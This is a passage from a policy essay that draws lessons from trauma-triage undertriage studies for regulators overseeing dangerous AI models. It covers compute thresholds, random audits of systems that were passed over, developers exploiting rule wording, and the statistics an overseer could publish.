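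In the example of the AI overseer with 1,000 systems, the rule missed 10 dangerous systems. These are 25% of all the dangerous systems (the undertriage rate) but only 1.1% of the 874 systems the rule left alone. Randomly sampling those 874 systems gives an estimate of the 1.1% figure, which an overseer would also prefer to announce. To estimate undertriage, the overseer has to multiply the sampled rate by 874 to get the estimated number of misses. Undertriage is that number divided by the sum of the estimated misses and the dangerous systems already found.

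### What revising the rules achieves

In 2015 Ontario replaced its ambulance criteria with ones based on the 2011 American guideline. Among other changes, it raised the blood pressure cut-off from 80 to 90 and told crews to use a lower triage threshold for older patients. After adjusting for changes in patient mix, Tillmann and colleagues found that undertriage dropped immediately by 15.2%, with a margin of error from 6% to 23%, and then rose by 2.4% a year. These are proportional changes, so a rate of 63.5%, the study's overall average, would fall to about 54% and then climb by a little over one percentage point a year. At that pace the gain would disappear in about seven years.

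Undertriage was already rising by 1.0% a year before the change, so the new criteria seem to have lowered the level of undertriage without stopping its rise. Without the adjustment, severely injured patients were 7.5% less likely to go straight to a trauma center in 2019 than in 2009.

Tillmann and colleagues suspect that the training that came with the new criteria produced much of the benefit, and that crews later went back to their old habits. They recommend continuing audits and feedback. Their explanation is an informed guess, because they had no ambulance records and some of the patients probably made their own way to hospital. The other figures partly fit this explanation. Overtriage fell by 3.8% a year after the rollout while undertriage rose, which suggests that crews became more reluctant to send anyone to a trauma center rather than worse at recognizing severe injuries. The American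 physicians who played a triage game also lost much of the benefit within months.

An evaluation that ended a year after Ontario's change would have shown a clear success. An AI overseer that revises its criteria should therefore schedule several later measurements in advance. At least one should come years later, after the people who attended the training have moved to other jobs.

The Swedish revision instead reduced calls for the smaller team by 46%, from 988 to 531, while calls for the full team, overtriage and deaths within 30 days stayed about the same. The new criteria saved considerable staff time but didn't find more of the severely injured, and people aged 60 or over still had nearly three times the odds of being missed. Linder and colleagues conclude that the new criteria are safe. They are probably right, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because one of the five hospitals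 also changed who did the sorting. Without that hospital, the share of severely injured patients who didn't get the full team rose from 53.7% to 67.6%. That increase could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real one.

A new rule can also fail to reach the people who are supposed to use it. Newgard and colleagues report that only 17% of American states fully adopted the 2006 field triage guideline, while 61% kept an older version or used a different protocol. They add that in a study of six metropolitan regions, only one had adopted the latest guideline within two years.

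AI rules should spread faster, because a regulator that changes a compute threshold changes it for every developer at once. But they also go out of date faster than trauma criteria. A blood pressure of 85 means much the same as it did in 1976, whereas *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability. If the compute needed halved every year, a developer could match a model at the 10²⁵ threshold with a tenth of the compute in a little over three years. The rule would miss a larger number of dangerous models each year, even if every developer followed it. The European Commission can change its threshold, but the threshold doesn't update automatically, so it is worth writing a fixed review date into the rule.

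### Where medicine stops being a guide

Patients don't adjust their blood pressure to fall just outside medical criteria, but AI developers can read the rules and plan around them. Distillation and extra computing during use can keep a capable model below a training compute threshold, and Ansari cites another method, expanding an existing model. Although these methods are possible, apparently nobody has yet documented a developer who held a training run below 10²⁵ operations to avoid the EU's rules.

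There is better evidence of companies taking advantage of a rule's wording. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes New York City's Local Law 144 as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, the law has applied to employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion, but only if the tools "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. The researcher Jacob Metcalf says in NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) that this gives employers "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether the law covers them.

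Few employers seem to have decided that the law applies to them. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that about 25 companies had filed audits by September 2024 and that the city had brought no enforcement action. It also found that the law had put some employers off using the tools altogether. Gerchick (2025) collected every public audit as of early November 2024 and found them for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

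Those numbers don't prove evasion. Some of the companies may hire nobody in New York, some may have dropped their tools, and some may be breaking the law openly. The city can't tell these groups apart, because an employer who decides the law doesn't apply has no duty to tell anyone. The EU avoids this problem by requiring providers to register the systems they exempt from its high-risk rules.

Developers of the largest models have also taken advantage of labels. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking an international safety pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information. Google had called the release "experimental" and said it would publish a report at the full launch, although it had already given the model to all its free users. The pledge was voluntary, so this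 is weak evidence of how a company would treat a legal duty, but it does show that the timing of a safety report can depend on what counts as a "release".

Random examination becomes more valuable when developers adapt to the rules, because they can't reduce a system's chance of selection to zero by changing its product description or training plan. If many models fall just below a compute threshold and few just above it, developers are probably deliberately staying below it. To see that pattern, the overseer needs accurate compute figures for models below the threshold, which is another reason to require notification at a lower level. Outside estimates that are wrong by a factor of two would obscure the pattern.

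An overseer can't wait for harm to find out whether it missed a dangerous AI model. A hospital knows within days how badly a patient was hurt, but a dangerous model may do no visible harm for years, or may never do any because nobody happened to misuse it. The overseer therefore has to treat a full examination as the reference standard, even though the examination may itself be wrong.

An overseer should therefore keep its records and the right to test old models again, so that examiners can later use better tests on a sample of the systems they once passed over or cleared. It should treat its undertriage figures as provisional and correct them when new tests find dangers that the old ones missed, much as statistical agencies revise their estimates of economic growth.

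**An AI overseer would have few cases to learn from.** Tillmann and colleagues had 37,174 severely injured patients, enough to estimate undertriage to within half a percentage point. An AI overseer might confirm ten dangerous systems in several years. If its rule had missed two of them, undertriage would be 20%, with a 95% range from about 3% to 56%. With so few cases, the overseer could detect the effect of changing its criteria only if that effect were very large.

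With numbers this small, an overseer learns more by investigating each miss in detail, much as aviation investigators do after a crash, than by comparing yearly percentages. Overseers in different countries could also pool their random samples, provided they agree on what counts as needing scrutiny. Five overseers that each sampled 20 systems a year would have a combined annual sample of 100. The pooled figure would describe the average of their rules, though, so one country's bad rule could go unnoticed if the other four were good.

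**One missed AI system can harm many people.** A missed model can underlie thousands of applications or help someone make a weapon, whereas an ambulance crew that misjudges an injury harms one patient. An average undertriage rate counts a missed system that sorts CVs the same as one that gives advice on weapons, so the overseer should report misses separately for each level of possible harm.

Sampling passed-over systems can't provide enough reassurance about the worst kinds of harm. To show that fewer than one in a million is dangerous, examiners would need to check about three million and find no dangerous ones. It would be better for examiners to briefly check every system that could plausibly do such harm, and to take precautions that don't depend on sorting systems correctly, such as isolating every new model during tests. These recommendations are inferred from the difference in stakes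 between AI oversight and trauma care, and trauma care has nothing comparable to test them against.

### Figures an overseer should publish

A yearly report could be short and still let outsiders check how well the rules and the experts are doing:

- The number of systems on the list, and how many unlisted ones came to light during the year.
- How many systems each mandatory criterion selected, how many of those examiners have finished with, and how many needed scrutiny.
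- How many passed-over systems examiners sampled at random, how they chose them, how many misses they found, and the upper 95% limit.
- Estimated undertriage as a share of all dangerous systems, with its range.
- Needless examinations, both as a share of all examinations and as an estimated share of all harmless systems.
- The number of upward overrides, and how many of the added systems turned out to need scrutiny.
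- The number of downward overrides, how many of the exempted systems examiners later checked at random, and how many of those needed scrutiny after all.
- Incidents involving systems that had escaped selection.
- The date of the last change to the criteria, with the same figures for every year since.

Collecting the outcomes of upward overrides takes no extra work, because every added system is examined anyway. Exempted systems are not, so they need a separate random sample. In the earlier comparison of override designs, which assumed a weaker rule and 30 dangerous systems, experts exempt 61 systems, of which 2.7 on average are dangerous (4.4%). Both the rule and the experts pass over another 835, of which 6 are dangerous (0.7%). Randomly checking exempted systems therefore finds about six times as many dangerous ones per examination as checking those 835. One year of checks still won't settle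 much, because even if a sample of 30 exempted systems contained no dangerous ones, the upper limit on the dangerous share would be 10%, or about 6 of the 61.

The overseer can publish all of this without naming a developer or revealing how a test works. If the European Commission published how many rebuttals it received and how many it accepted each year, outsiders could calculate for the first time how often it makes downward overrides.
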